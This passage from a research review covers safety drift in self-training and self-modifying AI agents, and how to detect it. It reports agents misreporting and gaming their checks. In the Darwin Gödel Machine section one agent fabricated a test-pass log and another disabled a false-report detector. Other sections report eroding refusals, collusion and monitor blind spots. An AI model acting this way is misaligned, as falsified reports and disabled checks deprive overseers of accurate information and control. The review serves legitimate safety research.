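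Another experiment tested whether a model that writes most of the pool pulls the others toward its own style. Phi-2, whose initial text differed most from the rest, wrote up to 90% of the pool, but the other models never ended up closer to it than they did with equal shares. The whole group drifted more slowly, and after five generations it was about two and a half generations behind. Phi-2 itself drifted slowly when it wrote most of the pool, so it kept adding text typical of an earlier stage. When Qwen3-1.7B wrote half of the pool, the group did not slow down.

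Human text also reduced drift. Compared with a pool that was half Phi-2's text, drift was 20% lower when a quarter of the pool was human text and 42% lower when half was, though the models still moved along the same route. Each human share was tested in only one run. The models also restarted from their original weights each time, which limits how far the results apply to other loops. If training continued from the previous weights, one supplier's influence could build up.

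### A model that writes its own lessons

In these experiments the models wrote text without aiming to teach their successors anything. SEAL, short for Self-Adapting LLMs, trains a model to write text that is useful for its own training. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, call such a text a self-edit. In their main experiment, the aim is to get the facts of a short passage into the model's weights:

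1. The model reads the passage and writes several self-edits, each a list of implications of what it has read.
2. For each self-edit, a separate copy of the model trains on the passage and the self-edit. This is the inner update.
3. Each copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it, and its accuracy determines the reward.
4. The model then trains to write self-edits like the one that helped most. This is the outer update, and the next round starts from the resulting model.

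The inner update changes the knowledge stored in a copy of the model, and the outer update changes how the model writes lessons. Self-edits can also specify training settings, such as how fast the weights change.

The method works well for single passages. Qwen2.5-7B answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before training and 33.5% after training on the passage alone. Adding self-edits raised this to 39.7%, and after two outer rounds with 50 passages each, the improved self-edits raised it to 47.0%. Training on lessons written by the much larger GPT-4.1 gave 46.3%.

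These figures come from copies of the model that each learned one passage. Zweiger and colleagues also gave a single model a stream of passages, applied a self-edit for each one and kept every update. After each update, they retested the model on all earlier passages. Its accuracy on those passages gradually declined, although the model did not collapse completely.

The reward helps explain the decline because it depends only on questions about the current passage. A self-edit that erases earlier facts gets the same reward as an equally effective one that preserves them, so the outer loop does not favour self-edits that protect old knowledge. Zweiger and colleagues had not tried to train for retention, so the test shows what happens without safeguards, not the best that self-edits could achieve.

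The text a model writes for its own training can also get worse. Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, repeated the single-passage experiment with Qwen3-8B but left the original passage out of the training data, so the model learned only from its own text. They first asked it to rewrite each passage in several ways. Accuracy on passages outside the outer loop's training set fell from 50.3% to 40.7% over four outer rounds (each figure has a margin of error of about 3 points), even though the model trained in every round on only the two most successful of 15 rewrites for each passage.

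The rewrites also became shorter over these rounds. Cheong and colleagues suggest that selection may have favoured short rewrites because they contain fewer factual errors, and that the model gradually learned to leave out facts. Selecting rewrites that scored well by chance (the winner's curse) may also have contributed, since each passage has only about five questions. With an instruction to list implications instead, accuracy rose from 20.3% to 27.4%.

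In another version, the model wrote the instructions for its self-edits and chose the training settings, using the two best and two worst earlier attempts as examples. Accuracy was 4.4% at first because the model had picked a learning rate that badly damaged its copies. Accuracy rose to 45.1% after two rounds, then fell to 36.5%. Meanwhile, the five instructions the model proposed in each round became almost identical, and a measure of their overlap rose from 0.81 to 0.98.

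These results do not show that SEAL itself degrades in this way. Besides omitting the passage, Cheong and colleagues used a newer model that had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, kept training settings tuned for the older model, and reinforced two self-edits per passage instead of SEAL's one. They list all of these as possible causes. Omitting the passage is a plausible cause, since including it would have tied every round to text the model had not written.

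### Safety before and after self-training

Forgetting a passage is a loss of capability, but self-training might also make models less safe. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Your Agent May Misevolve* by comparing models from three published methods before and after self-training. They use "misevolution" to mean self-evolution that deviates in unintended and harmful ways.

In Absolute Zero, one model plays two roles without outside training data. The proposer writes coding puzzles and earns a reward for those the model can learn from. The solver earns a reward for correct answers, which a Python program checks. Shao and colleagues tested four versions, two starting from general base models and two from coding models. A base model has learned to continue text but has not been trained to follow instructions or decline harmful requests.

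Three of the tests present harmful requests directly and measure the share of safe responses. RedCode-Gen contains requests for malicious code and measures the refusal rate. Shao and colleagues ran it only on the coding models.

| Starting model | HarmBench, 400 requests | HEx-PHI, 300 requests | SALAD-Bench, about 21,300 requests | RedCode-Gen, 160 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 7B | 64.0% → 59.5% | 59.0% → 56.3% | 75.4% → 69.2% | – |
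| Base, 14B | 64.8% → 57.0% | 70.3% → 58.7% | 78.2% → 70.8% | – |
| Coder, 7B | 70.5% → 63.5% | 70.0% → 59.3% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Coder, 14B | 66.5% → 60.8% | 55.3% → 45.0% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

All 14 scores fell. A single HarmBench result would be weak evidence, because the sampling error of a difference is about 3 points with 400 requests. But on SALAD-Bench, the error is under half a point and scores fell by 6 to 9 points. The largest change was in malicious code, where the smaller coding model refused 50 of the 160 requests before training and one afterward. Each row compares one trained model with its starting point, so the table can't show how much the result would vary if someone repeated the training.

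AgentGen generates simulated environments, creates planning tasks in them and trains an agent on solutions to those tasks. The starting model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, is larger, with 70 billion weights, and had already been trained to follow instructions. After self-training, it also behaved safely less often on a benchmark of 2,000 situations where an agent can cause harm.

SEAgent operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. A second component sets it practice tasks that become harder as it improves. Shao and colleagues tested it on 140 cases from RiOSWorld, a safety benchmark for such agents. The share of cases in which it completed an unsafe action rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. The share rose from 18.2% to 71.4% in phishing-website cases, but fell from 44.4% to 12.5% in cases involving reCAPTCHA, a check meant to keep out automated programs. Each scenario had only about 14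 cases, so the figures for individual scenarios are rough, but the overall rise is probably more than sampling error.

An agent that gets better at using a computer will complete more tasks of every kind, including unsafe ones, so completing more unsafe tasks does not necessarily mean it has become less cautious. Shao and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o judge whether the agent intended an unsafe action, and the rate of unsafe intent also rose in most scenarios. In one case, a user asked the agent to add a horrific picture to an ordinary video to frighten viewers on social media. The original agent refused, but the self-trained one began editing.

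### How the decline builds up

Comparing two endpoints doesn't show whether a decline was gradual or sudden. Shao and colleagues therefore ran Absolute Zero's training themselves on the 7B base and coding models for 200 steps and measured the share of safe responses on HarmBench every 10 steps. The smoothed curves slope downward over the run, and the researchers conclude that safety erodes a little with each step.

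The trend supports this better than any single step does, because each measurement has a sampling error of about 2.4 points, which could hide or mimic a small change between neighbouring checkpoints. A developer who compares each version only with its immediate parent may therefore never notice the decline, even when the last version is clearly less safe than the first. The series covers two small models and cannot show whether the decline would continue or level off after 200 steps.

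The choice of models limits the other results too. Before self-training, the 7B base model already gave unsafe responses to 36% of the HarmBench requests, so the experiment measured the loss of a weak safeguard. Current commercial models have had much more safety training, which might make their refusals harder to weaken or might allow a larger drop in safety. The AgentGen result shows that the effect is not confined to small base models, but one 70-billion-weight model from 2024 is weak evidence of how the strongest current systems would behave. Shao and colleagues tested leading commercial models, but with changes to memory and tools, not self-training.

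### Why harmless data can weaken refusals

Shao and colleagues observed the decline even when the self-generated data contained nothing explicitly unsafe, so the models could not have learned harmful behaviour by copying it, at least not in any obvious way. They offer two hypotheses that apply to self-training. One is that safety training, which developers usually add late, may change a model only superficially, so further training can easily undo it. The other is that self-training keeps rewarding the model for reaching a goal, which may strengthen a general tendency to complete whatever someone asks.

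The second explanation fits the design of Absolute Zero, which never rewards the model for declining a puzzle. A request for malware resembles a coding puzzle, and the same weights produce the response to both, so training the model to answer puzzles with code could also make it more likely to answer malware requests with code. This would explain why refusals almost disappeared on RedCode-Gen but safe responses fell by only 6 to 7 points on HarmBench for the same models. The two tests are not fully comparable, though, because RedCode-Gen counts only clear refusals, while HarmBench can also count a failed attempt to help as safe.

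Absolute Zero uses reinforcement learning, which caused relatively little forgetting in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments. That is weak evidence that the model will keep refusing harmful requests, because the training never includes any.

It is less clear whether the decline happened because the model wrote its own training data. Qi and colleagues reported in 2024 that ordinary fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when users do not intend it. Training on coding problems written by people might have weakened refusals just as much, and comparing one model before and after self-training cannot rule this out. Self-training does make it harder to include refusals among the training examples, a common precaution in ordinary fine-tuning, because in Absolute Zero the model chooses what it practises.

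## How drift arises when prompts, memory, tools and code are rewritten

Self-training changes a model's weights, but an agent can also drift while its weights stay fixed, because a model's response depends on everything it reads. The harness assembles that text from the user's request, standing instructions, stored notes, descriptions of tools and the results of earlier steps. If M is the fixed model and c_t(x) is the full text that the harness builds around request x in generation t, the agent gives response y with probability

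π_t(y | x) = M(y | c_t(x)).

Rewriting the harness changes c_t, and therefore π_t, even though M stays the same. After many rewrites, the model's context may contain pages of advice from earlier tasks, and this advice may be unlike anything in its training or safety tests. The harness also determines what the model's outputs do. For example, a command to delete old files has different consequences once a new tool can reach the backups.

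A safety test of the model alone can't detect this kind of drift, because the test leaves out the part that changed. But a developer who has kept the old harness can restore it exactly.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites itself

A Gödel machine, proposed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, is a hypothetical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are out of reach for real AI systems, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with benchmark tests. Their system starts from one simple coding agent, which can run commands and view or replace whole files. Each of its 80 rounds works as follows:

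1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents.
2. A reasoning model reads the parent's record of a task that it failed and proposes a general improvement. On one of the two benchmarks, it sometimes receives a standing goal instead, such as ending empty submissions.
3. The parent carries out the proposal in its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks. Promising children go on to a set of 50 or 60, and the strongest may attempt 200.
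5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent.

Selection therefore acts mainly through the choice of parents. Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, reanalyzed the project's public logs and gives the rule. An agent with score s and c children becomes the next parent with probability proportional to

σ(10(s − 0.5)) / (1 + c), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^{−z}).

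A childless agent that solves 50% of tasks has a selection weight of 0.5, about ten times that of a childless agent that solves 20% (0.047). Once the better agent has ten children, its weight falls to 0.045, and the weaker agent, if still childless, is slightly more likely to be chosen. Low-scoring agents can therefore still produce successful descendants.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues used SWE-bench, which has problems from real Python projects, and Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The table gives the best scores on the tasks used during the search.

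| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always changes the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always changes the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Three Polyglot runs of the full system averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. On the whole Polyglot benchmark, however, the best agent rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. This gain was smaller than the one on the search tasks, which is consistent with overfitting and the winner's curse.

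Some of the improvement carried over to new conditions. The agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. But the harness evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini added only 1.2 to 1.3 points on that benchmark when Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran it with two Claude models instead. The effect of a harness depends on the model inside it, so a developer who upgrades the model needs to test the new combination.

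### Many behaviours change when the score barely moves

The successful edits gave the agent finer editing tools, several attempts at each task and a record of earlier attempts. Rong He compared parent agents with their children on the SWE-bench tasks that both had attempted. A typical edit repaired about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6, so the outcome changed on about 13 tasks (22%) while the score changed by only about one task. Some of these changes are noise, because each agent was tested only once.

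The edits also showed no sign of helping more with the failures that prompted them than with the parent's other failures. In 145 cases, the system had drawn the failed task at random from all the parent's failures, so it can be compared fairly with the rest. The child solved that task in 8.3% of cases and the parent's other failed tasks 11.6% of the time. The feedback may still have been useful, because an edit can help in general without helping more on the task that prompted it.

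Rong He then simulated the loop with edits whose average effect on the score was zero. Selection alone raised the best score to a median of 51%, close to the 50% in the real runs. The simulation's settings came from those same runs, so the result shows only that selection among undirected edits could explain the rise. If that explanation is right, the loop samples broad changes to behaviour and keeps those that happen to help with coding, whatever else they change.

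*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two later systems that vary the design. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by the performance of an agent's whole line of descendants, a measure much like the lineage exponent in Harris's theory. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools while it works.

### False records and a defeated measure

When a harness stores an agent's outputs, an error in one of them can become input to later steps. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, which took part in the project, describes an agent that wrote a fake log showing that software tests had passed when it had not run them. The log stayed in the agent's context, and the agent later treated its code as tested.

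The researchers then gave the system a score for avoiding such false reports. Many versions made real progress, but in one run an agent got a perfect score by disabling the detection of false reports instead of solving the problem. It had been explicitly instructed not to do this. Sakana AI says the team caught it easily because the archive records every change, but a person still had to look, since the perfect score didn't reveal it.

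Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran everything in isolated environments with time limits and found no harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents, but their coding benchmarks did not measure refusals.

### What accumulated experience does to refusals

Shao and colleagues measured refusals directly in their study of misevolution. Their clearest result on memory comes from SE-Agent, a coding agent that summarizes its past attempts into strategies and reads them before new tasks. The researchers ran it with Qwen3-Coder-480B and let it evolve for three rounds on SWE-bench Verified. They then gave it the 160 requests for malicious code in RedCode-Gen, with and without the accumulated strategies.

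| | Refused | Produced working malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Without memory | 99.4% (159 requests) | 0.6% (1 request) |
| With three rounds of memory | 54.4% (87 requests) | 20.6% (33 requests) |

The weights were identical in both rows. If refusing and not refusing are the only two outcomes, these rates give a KL divergence of about 1.6 nats from the memory-free agent.

The strategies came from fixing ordinary software bugs, so nobody had planted harmful advice. The comparison doesn't show which part of the memory mattered, though. Advice to find a solution despite all obstacles might weaken refusals, but so might any long text about programming placed before the request. Testing the agent with an equally long but neutral text would help separate these explanations.

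For a second group of memory experiments, which did not use an evolved agent, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases by hand in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case contains a history of actions and the feedback they received, followed by a new request. In one medical case, the history favours reassuring the patient, and Gemini-2.5-Pro recommended deep breathing to a new patient who had been shot.

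The seven models tested gave unsafe responses 71.8% of the time on average with the memories and never without them, which is strong evidence that the memories caused the failures. The test doesn't measure how often an agent would collect such misleading memories by itself, because the researchers chose them.

In one simulation, Shao and colleagues did let the memory grow. A customer-service agent dealt with simulated users for 100 rounds and was given ten test requests every ten rounds. It behaved safely until round 60, when its safety suddenly collapsed. Shortly before, according to the logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it associated refunds with good ratings. This is a plausible cause, since a single memory can influence every later conversation, though ten requests per test give only a coarse measure of safety. The decline during Absolute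 Zero's self-training, by contrast, built up over many steps.

### Reused tools and rearranged work

A stored tool can fail when an agent reuses it in a setting where the tool's assumptions no longer hold. In one case from Shao and colleagues, an agent built a tool to remove personal details from customer data, using a fixed list of fields such as name and phone number. It later used the same tool on medical records and left in ages and postal codes, which can be enough to identify a patient.

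To measure how often this happens, the researchers wrote 25 pairs of tasks, each aimed at a different kind of security flaw. The first task in each pair was harmless and gave the agent a reason to build a tool, such as one that unpacks archive files. In the second task, the same kind of operation could be dangerous. For example, an archive might be designed to overwrite system files.

Across eight models, agents handled the second task unsafely in 56% to 76% of cases, averaging 65.5%. In about half of these unsafe cases the tool was flawed, and in the rest the agent skipped a necessary check when applying a sound tool. These rates alone don't show that storing tools makes agents less safe, because an agent that wrote new code for the second task might make the same mistakes. However, a flawed stored tool repeats its mistake every time it runs.

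Agents were even worse at rejecting dangerous tools from outside. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked agents to turn the resulting 371 samples into tools. The most cautious of six models refused 7.3% of them. The danger here comes from an attacker, so this is a weakness of agents that collect tools rather than drift they produce themselves.

The workflow experiment used AFlow, a program that rearranges the steps in which an agent calls its model. AFlow started with a single call to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and spent 20 rounds searching for an arrangement that did better on short programming problems. The winning workflow generated three answers independently and had the model combine or choose among them. On RedCode-Gen, the refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the share of requests that yielded working malicious code rose from 54.4% to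 83.1%.

No single step in this workflow looks dangerous. Shao and colleagues found that the final step tended to select the most detailed answer, which for a malicious request was often the most harmful one. If each attempt refused independently with probability 0.363, and the final step always selected a non-refusal when there was one, the workflow would refuse only when all three attempts did. The probability of that is 0.363³ = 0.048, close to the measured 5.6%. Real attempts at the same request are more alike than this assumes, so the calculation illustrates the mechanism but doesn't confirm that it explains the whole fall in the refusal rate.

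### Sudden tipping or gradual decline

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) propose in *Alignment Tipping Process* that such changes follow a general pattern. An agent starts out following the rules from its training, learns from experience that breaking them brings more reward, and at some point switches to a strategy driven by immediate rewards. The switch then reinforces itself. In their experiments, the agent's weights stay fixed while each new prompt includes its growing record of past decisions and rewards.

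In the first test setting, a single agent solves mathematics problems either with a coding tool, which subtracts 0.7 units from its reward, or by reasoning directly, which subtracts 0.2. A correct answer adds 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The tool is therefore worth using only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 42 percentage points on an easy problem, or 10 on a hard one. Skipping the tool is usually sensible on easy problems, and the test checks whether the agent carries that habit over to hard ones.

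The agents saw zero to five easy problems before the hard ones. Han and colleagues tested GPT-4.1-mini and three versions of Qwen3-4B: the original, one trained to use the tool with GRPO, and one trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. Each cell shows tool use and then accuracy on hard problems.

| Easy problems first | GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B, DPO | Qwen3-4B, GRPO |
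|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.6% / 32.5% | 45.2% / 54.8% | 59.2% / 62.4% | 57.3% / 59.2% |
| 1 | 47.8% / 26.8% | 52.9% / 52.9% | 58.6% / 52.9% | 41.4% / 52.2% |
| 2 | 45.2% / 19.7% | 38.2% / 52.2% | 45.2% / 43.3% | 32.5% / 55.4% |
| 3 | 45.9% / 22.3% | 32.5% / 47.8% | 36.9% / 52.2% | 26.8% / 52.9% |
| 4 | 49.7% / 26.8% | 27.4% / 52.2% | 37.6% / 44.6% | 22.3% / 52.2% |
| 5 | 47.1% / 25.5% | 24.8% / 50.3% | 28.7% / 49.0% | 17.2% / 45.2% |

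The table shows a clear but gradual decline in tool use by the Qwen models, with no threshold. The GRPO version lost 16 points after the first easy problem and then between 4 and 9 points at each further step. Han and colleagues place the steepest fall between two and three easy problems, but the Qwen models lost more on average between one and two. GPT-4.1-mini's tool use dropped once and then levelled off.

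The DPO version lost 9.5 points of accuracy after one easy problem while its tool use hardly changed, so less tool use doesn't fully explain the loss of accuracy either. The percentages are consistent with a test of 157 hard problems, which would give each figure a sampling error of about 4 points, so small changes in accuracy mean little.

In the second test setting, eight agents interact and see what the others did. One version is a game in which each agent decides whether to collude. If at least t agents collude, each colluder's capital grows by 20%, but if fewer do, each colluder loses 20%. Agents that stay out keep what they have. Han and colleagues first trained Qwen3-8B not to collude. With t = 4, DPO lowered the collusion rate from 76.8% to 57.1%, and GRPO to 35.7%.

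Over three rounds, collusion rose when success required two or four colluders and fell, often to nearly zero, when it required six or eight. The payoffs create this threshold, because an agent expects to gain by joining whenever it thinks success is more likely than not. When four colluders are required (t = 4), an agent needs three of the other seven to collude. If each did so independently with probability 0.357, the chance of getting at least three would be 48%, just below the 50% break-even point, so one early success or failure could move the group toward or away from collusion. In one recorded game, five agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third.

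In the other version, two groups negotiate over a number that one wants to raise and the other wants to lower. An agent violates its role when its proposal doesn't move the number in its group's direction. With GPT models, violations accelerated around the third of six rounds, which looks more like tipping. With the original Qwen model, most of the increase came immediately after the first round. The DPO-trained Qwen model kept violations low throughout, so prior training held up better here than in the other experiments.

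The evidence is stronger for drift under misleading rewards than for a general tipping point. But a tipping point can occur when agents copy one another, or when one memorable success changes a rule that an agent applies everywhere.

### Whether the failure would have happened anyway

Agents make unsafe choices even when they have not changed, so a failure after self-evolution may have another cause. To account for this, *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) pairs each evolving agent with a copy that cannot change itself. Both work for a fictional user whose emails, calendar, finances and health records fill 89 files.

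The benchmark has 48 sequences of ten tasks. The first five tasks put ordinary pressure on the evolving agent to be faster or more thorough, and it may respond by rewriting one part of its harness: its standing instructions, its memory handling, or its tools and skills. The researchers then freeze the agent and run five safety tests, each of which both it and an unchanged copy could complete safely. For example, an agent might learn to combine information from several files when preparing for a doctor's visit, then do the same when an employer asks a question. A failure counts if the unchanged copy behaves safely and a language-model judge traces the failure to an earlier self-edit.

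With three models, the evolved agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests (43.9%), and the unchanged copies failed none. The evolved agents also completed more tasks, 47.2% compared with 35.7%. The unchanged copies failed none largely because of how Das and colleagues chose the tests. They kept tests that the unchanged agent had passed, then rewrote each one up to five times in search of a version that only the evolved agent would fail. This method can show that such failures exist, but not how common they are in normal use. Das and colleagues acknowledge that their cases may not be representative.

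A better estimate comes from all 3,435 versions of the tests that the search tried, including those it discarded.

| Result | Versions of the tests |
|---|---|
| Both agents failed | 591 |
| Only the evolved agent failed | 514 |
| Only the unchanged agent failed | 242 |
| Neither failed | 2,088 |

The evolved agents failed 32.2% of these versions, and the unchanged ones failed 24.3%. More than half of the evolved agents' failures also occurred without self-evolution. Evolution can't have caused the 242 cases in the third row, so they indicate how many failures arise by chance. If chance also produced 242 of the 514 cases in which only the evolved agents failed, evolution would account for about 270. This estimate is rough because some self-edits may have prevented failures.

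Even this comparison is affected by selection, since the search targeted failures in evolved agents. The paper's very small p-values also overstate the certainty, because they treat all versions as separate cases when many are rewrites of the same test. The 8-point gap is still reasonable evidence that self-evolution increased unsafe behaviour in this setting.

Among the selected tests, changes to tools and skills led to failures most often (55.8%), followed by instructions (38.8%) and memory (37.1%). One rewritten tool removed sensitive details only if the agent requested this, instead of by default. Such a flaw may leave no trace in the agent's reasoning. A monitor that read the reasoning of one model, Kimi K2.5, caught about nine in ten failures caused by instructions or memory, but only 54.8% of those caused by tools, and it wrongly flagged 9.7% of safe cases.

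The pairing links a failure to self-evolution as a whole. Das and colleagues say that attributing the failure to a particular note or tool would require a second agent that differs from the evolved one only in that item.

### Changes that are unsafe only together

A failure can't be blamed on a single item when it results from a combination of items. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. One update to an agent's prompt adds Bob to the group of people who may see bank accounts, and a separate update to its memory adds the details of a new account. Either update is harmless without the other, but together they give Bob access to the account.

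The researchers combined updates from several existing methods in one harness running Qwen3-32B and tested each pair with neither update, the first alone, the second alone, and both. A pair qualified only if the original harness was safe and each update alone kept the agent safe and useful. It counted as a failure if using both updates led to a violation that could be traced to their combination in the record of the agent's actions.

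| Benchmark | Qualifying pairs | Failures | Failures left by the monitor | Failures left by checking every action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking) | 157 | 22 (14.0%) | 2 | 1 |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 (18.2%) | 0 | 0 |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) | 1 | 0 |

The rates differ widely because the benchmarks offer different opportunities for updates to interact. The figure for Agent-SafetyBench is very imprecise, since 2 failures in 11 pairs are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 52%. Among 716 qualifying triples, the researchers also found 18 that failed even though each update and each pair of updates had passed.

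A loop that tests each child as a whole tests its new update together with the old ones, but only in the situations that the tests create. If no test task involves both Bob and the new account, a harmful combination can pass and cause harm much later. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. With ten versions each of memory, prompts and tools, there are 3 · 10² + 10³ = 1,300 ways to combine versions from two or three of these components, and one new version adds 120 more.

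Zhang, Liu and colleagues therefore built a monitor that keeps a map of which items might interact. When an update arrives, the monitor uses nearby items on the map to propose new combinations, and a small language model discards the implausible ones. While the agent works, the monitor tracks which items are in use. Once every item in a listed combination is in use, the monitor checks the agent's next action before it takes effect.

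The monitor failed to prevent 3 of the 43 failures from pairs, compared with 1 when the researchers checked every action. It examined only 20% to 34% of actions and added 20 to 33 seconds per task, while full checking added 81 to 140 seconds. Two other methods that test updates before accepting them failed to prevent 12 and 14 failures. However, the monitor depends on its map, so a dangerous combination can run unchecked if the small model discards it as implausible.

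## How drift can be detected

A loop can lose a safety behaviour without any single version looking much worse than its parent. Suppose an agent refuses 99% of harmful requests, and each generation loses 1% of its parent's refusal rate. The first child refuses about 98% of harmful requests. After 50 generations, the refusal rate is 99% × 0.99^50, or about 60%.

In their June 2026 survey, *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, Lin, Deng and colleagues use the same arithmetic to warn about losses too small for any single check to catch. The calculation assumes a constant loss, which the survey does not establish. The survey cites Han and colleagues as evidence that losses can suddenly speed up, and real losses might also level off, so the 60% is an illustration rather than a forecast.

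### Comparing with the parent or with an ancestor

A standard formula gives the number of prompts needed to tell two refusal rates p₁ and p₂ apart:

n ≈ (1.645 + 0.842)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of prompts for each version. The 1.645 limits false alarms to 5% in a one-sided test, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real loss. For the first child, the formula gives 6.18 · (0.0099 + 0.0195) / 0.0099² ≈ 1,850.

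| Generations since the ancestor | Refusal rate | Prompts per version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.0% | – |
| 1 | 98.0% | about 1,850 |
| 2 | 97.0% | about 620 |
| 5 | 94.1% | about 170 |
| 10 | 89.5% | about 71 |

Detecting one generation's loss takes about 26 times as many prompts as detecting ten generations' loss by comparison with the ancestor. With 400 prompts, the size of HarmBench, a developer would detect a single generation's loss only about 31% of the time. Frequent testing also causes false alarms. If nothing changes for 50 generations, 50 separate tests at the 5% significance level will produce two or three false alarms on average.

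Comparing a system with its parent is still useful for detecting sudden losses. If the refusal rate fell from 99% to 89.5% in one generation, 71 prompts would usually be enough to detect the drop and show when it happened. Comparing the system with a more distant ancestor would also detect the drop, but would not show when it happened.

The formula assumes different prompts for each version. Giving both versions the same prompts can reduce the number needed to detect one generation's loss to between 600 and 700, if every changed response is a new failure to refuse. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) similarly reduces the number of answers people have to judge. If both versions give the same final answer to a prompt, accuracy on that prompt has not changed, so nobody needs to label it.

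### A test that can stop at any time

The sample sizes above hold only if the developer fixes the number of prompts in advance. Checking the result after every prompt and stopping at the first significant one makes false alarms much more common. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem with a test based on betting, which also lets the developer tolerate small changes.

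The test sends each prompt to the reference model and the current model. A scoring program rates both responses between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the two sets of scores differ. After each prompt,

new wealth = old wealth · [1 + φ(b_ref) − φ(b_new)] / e^ε

where b_ref and b_new are the two scores, and ε is the tolerance. The function φ is a small neural network that learns from earlier prompts to give higher values to scores typical of the reference model.

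The distance between the models is the largest average difference φ(b_ref) − φ(b_new) that any allowed network could achieve. If this distance is at most ε, the term in square brackets averages at most 1 + ε, which never exceeds e^ε. The gambler's wealth then can't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The test raises an alarm at 20, so its false-alarm rate is at most 5% however often the developer checks.

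For example, if the difference were exactly 0.1 on every prompt, then with zero tolerance wealth would grow by 10% per prompt and reach 20 after 32 prompts. A tolerance of 0.02 would delay the alarm to 40 prompts, and with a tolerance of 0.1 the wealth would shrink. Real tests take longer because scores vary.

Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion weights to remove their safety training, and saved ten versions of each along the way. For Llama 3, the test detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time within 2,000 samples. The false alarm rate stayed below 5% for all three models.

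They also fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of ordinary language tasks. With a tolerance just large enough to cover a change in sampling settings, the test detected all five models every time. One of them had drifted further in toxicity than a model deliberately trained to refuse less. Detection rates fell as the tolerance rose toward that model's distance.

This method needs two adjustments for an evolutionary loop. The tolerance should limit each generation's distance from the fixed reference, because 50 permitted steps from parent to child could add up to 50 times the tolerance. If the developer runs a new test in every generation, each test also needs a stricter threshold. For an overall false-alarm rate of 5% over 50 generations, wealth would have to reach 1,000 instead of 20, which takes about 2.3 times as much evidence.

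The test responds to any difference in scores, including an improvement. When Richter and colleagues compared Llama 3 with a much better translation model, the test raised an alarm in nearly all runs after 100 samples. It can also miss a change that appears on very few prompts, such as a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. The test also needs a scoring program, and nobody has a reliable one for deception.

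*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) extends betting tests to audits where the auditor chooses what to test next based on earlier results. It also adds changepoint detection, which helps the test detect failures that begin partway through monitoring.

### When the scoring model changes

Many developers use a language model to judge the agent's responses. If the provider updates that model, scores can fall even though the agent hasn't changed. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, adds anchors, which are fixed responses that people have scored. The current judge regularly rescores the anchors while a separate test monitors the agent's ordinary work. Changes in the agent can't affect the anchors, so a growing gap between the judge's scores and the human ones must come from the judge.

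If both tests raise an alarm close together, the method attributes the change to the judge, because a changed judge makes the other alarm unreliable. In Li's main experiment, the method identified a change of judge model in all 60 runs. When Li gave the judge stricter scoring instructions, the method attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs. By comparison, an ordinary statistical test that Li repeated after every new score gave false alarms on 75% of streams with no change.

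The same paper shows how averaging can hide drift. In a partly simulated test, quality fell slightly on one topic and stayed the same on the others. A monitor that combined all topics never detected the fall, while one that tracked topics separately did.

When the method identifies the system as the cause of a problem, the agent may have become worse or may be receiving harder tasks. Developers need a record of the inputs to tell these apart. Tests on a fixed set of prompts have the opposite weakness, because they detect drift in behaviour but not in inputs.

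### Reading probabilities instead of responses

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). A small change in the model can shift these probabilities long before it changes a response. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses these shifts to check whether a company is still serving the same model.

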